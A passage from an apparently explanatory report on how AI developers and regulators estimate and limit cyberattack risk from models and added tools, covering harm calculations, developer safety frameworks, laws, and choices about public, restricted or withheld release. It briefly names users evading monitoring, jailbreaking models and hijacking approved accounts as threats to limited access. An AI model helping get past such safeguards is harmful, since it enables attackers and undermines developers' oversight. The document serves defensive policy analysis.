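The estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 for seven of the nine types of attack and lower for the other two. The two lower estimates are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers, because they came partly from the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline had. The calculations assume that attackers get past all safeguards and that defenders don't adapt. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

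To assess a tool with such a model, an evaluator could run the benchmark with and without the tool and convert both scores into expected losses. This might work for an attack toolkit, but it would miss most of the effect of a phone line or a bulk email service, which helps an attacker reach more people without helping a language model solve security puzzles. For those tools, the evaluator would have to estimate the number of attempts directly.

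Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar calculation but add a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. They set it at 1 for public access through an API, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher for a model that anyone can download. They use AISI's range "The Last Ones" instead of Cybench, one of the two benchmarks that Murray and colleagues used, because models now solve about 93% of Cybench.

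The researchers start from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage worldwide each year. They calculate that, for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the level under public release to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would cause roughly $67 billion a year in extra harm. The global damage estimate has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which alone moves the 1.5% target anywhere between 7.5% and 0.75%. The researchers also chose the attack volumes and release multipliers themselves, so the result is more useful for identifying what a developer would need to measure than for predicting how much harm to expect.

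Anterola and colleagues suggest that stronger safeguards should begin when a model first completes the whole range, using a harness and token budget fixed in advance. They base the rule on a lower confidence limit so that it won't depend on one lucky run, but with their method a single success always puts the limit above zero. Fixing the harness makes models easier to compare, but the test would not measure the effect of any toolkit added later.

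### What developers and regulators ask for

Developers' safety policies mostly define levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards, but they differ in how they treat tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to first describe specific attackers and attacks, then look for the bottlenecks where AI would help.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) is the clearest of the three main frameworks about testing. Google says it seeks to evaluate models with suitable harnesses, extra computation and other additions, to assess the systems that people are likely to build with those models. It makes a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model externally, and repeats it for a later version if performance has materially improved and the improvement could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. Google checks for such improvements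 after training runs, so a new tool for an unchanged model might not prompt a reassessment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes tools in its definition of Critical, the highest level of cyber risk. A model reaches that level if, with tools, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The framework covers agents as well as models, and OpenAI may also reassess an existing model when it significantly changes the model's deployment, such as by adding a major new feature. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which was still unreleased.

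The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The policy doesn't list a new tool for an existing model as a reason for a separate analysis, though a regular report could cover it. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

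The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers tools more directly. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should test them with harnesses and tools like those the models will have in use, and should elicit their capabilities as well as realistic attackers could. They may also have to update their risk report when a model gets access to additional tools. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate governance framework how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI.

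Under NIST's voluntary draft guidance from January 2025, developers in the United States should anticipate how people could misuse a model, then measure and manage that risk before release. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to address catastrophic risks, which both laws define as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. According to Anterola and colleagues, SB-53 penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, not for missing a standard shared by all companies. How thoroughly a developer tests its models with tools therefore depends largely on what it has promised to do.

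Rules that require retesting only for new models can miss changes in risk, because a new harness or toolkit can change results as much as a new model does. A developer could catch more of these changes by rerunning a small set of tests before launching any tool that acts on other systems, and doing a full assessment if the scores rise sharply.

### Releasing, restricting or limiting access

A developer with a potentially dangerous tool can release it to everyone, withhold it, or give it only to approved users. The choice depends on what attackers could use instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent succeeds in 10% of attacks with a plain command line, 45% with a free toolkit from the internet, and 50% with the developer's new toolkit. The new toolkit raises success by 40 percentage points over the command line, but withholding it would lower attackers' success by only 5 points,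 because they could use the free toolkit.

Attackers can often attach their own tools to a model, so restricting a tool works best when outsiders can't easily copy it. A cloud laboratory or a phone company can turn a customer away, and a tool that depends on private data is hard to rebuild. But a network-scanning script is easy to replace, and nobody can take it back once people have downloaded it. For tools like that, safeguards on the model are likely to achieve more, provided a company hosts the model and can see how people use it.

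The benefit to defenders can outweigh the help to attackers. RAND notes that AI may also be strengthening cyber defence, which tests of attacks alone don't measure. Suppose 1,000 companies have the same flaw, and attackers break into 10% of them each year. Then a new tool makes the flaw easy to find. Companies that use the tool fix the flaw, while attackers use it to break into 20% of the remaining companies each year. Break-ins fall from 100 a year to 80 if 60% of the companies use the tool, but rise to 120 if only 40% do.

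Giving defenders the tool first improves these numbers, since they can fix flaws before attackers get access. This is an argument for limited release, the approach Anthropic took with Mythos Preview. The argument is weaker where fixes are slow, as with old industrial equipment, or where there may be no flaw to fix, as with a tool that makes convincing phone calls.

Limited access also has to keep out the people who would do the most harm. Anterola and colleagues say that auditors checking this would need to know how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often users get round monitoring and jailbreak the model, and how often criminals take over approved accounts. Their target of 1.5% would leave little room for failure. If approved users' accounts gave attackers even 3% of the harmful access that a public release would, the extra harm would be twice the $1 billion limit.

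Developers also consider what their competitors offer. Google says in its framework that a release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This reasoning is sound for one release, but it can fail when every company uses it. If ten releases each add 2% to the total harm, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the total rises by about 22%.

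Anthropic's policy addresses this problem in part. The company promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. But Anthropic no longer promises to meet its recommended standards regardless of what competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards. Anthropic now argues that a careful developer that paused alone might let less careful ones set the pace.

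When estimates of harm can differ by a factor of ten, it helps to be able to reverse a decision. A developer can't withdraw a tool after publishing it for download, but one that starts with approved users can widen access later if little goes wrong. This is a reason to limit access at first to tools that could cause severe harm and that attackers can't already get elsewhere. Delaying the wider release of a tool that only repackages free software would mostly inconvenience defenders.
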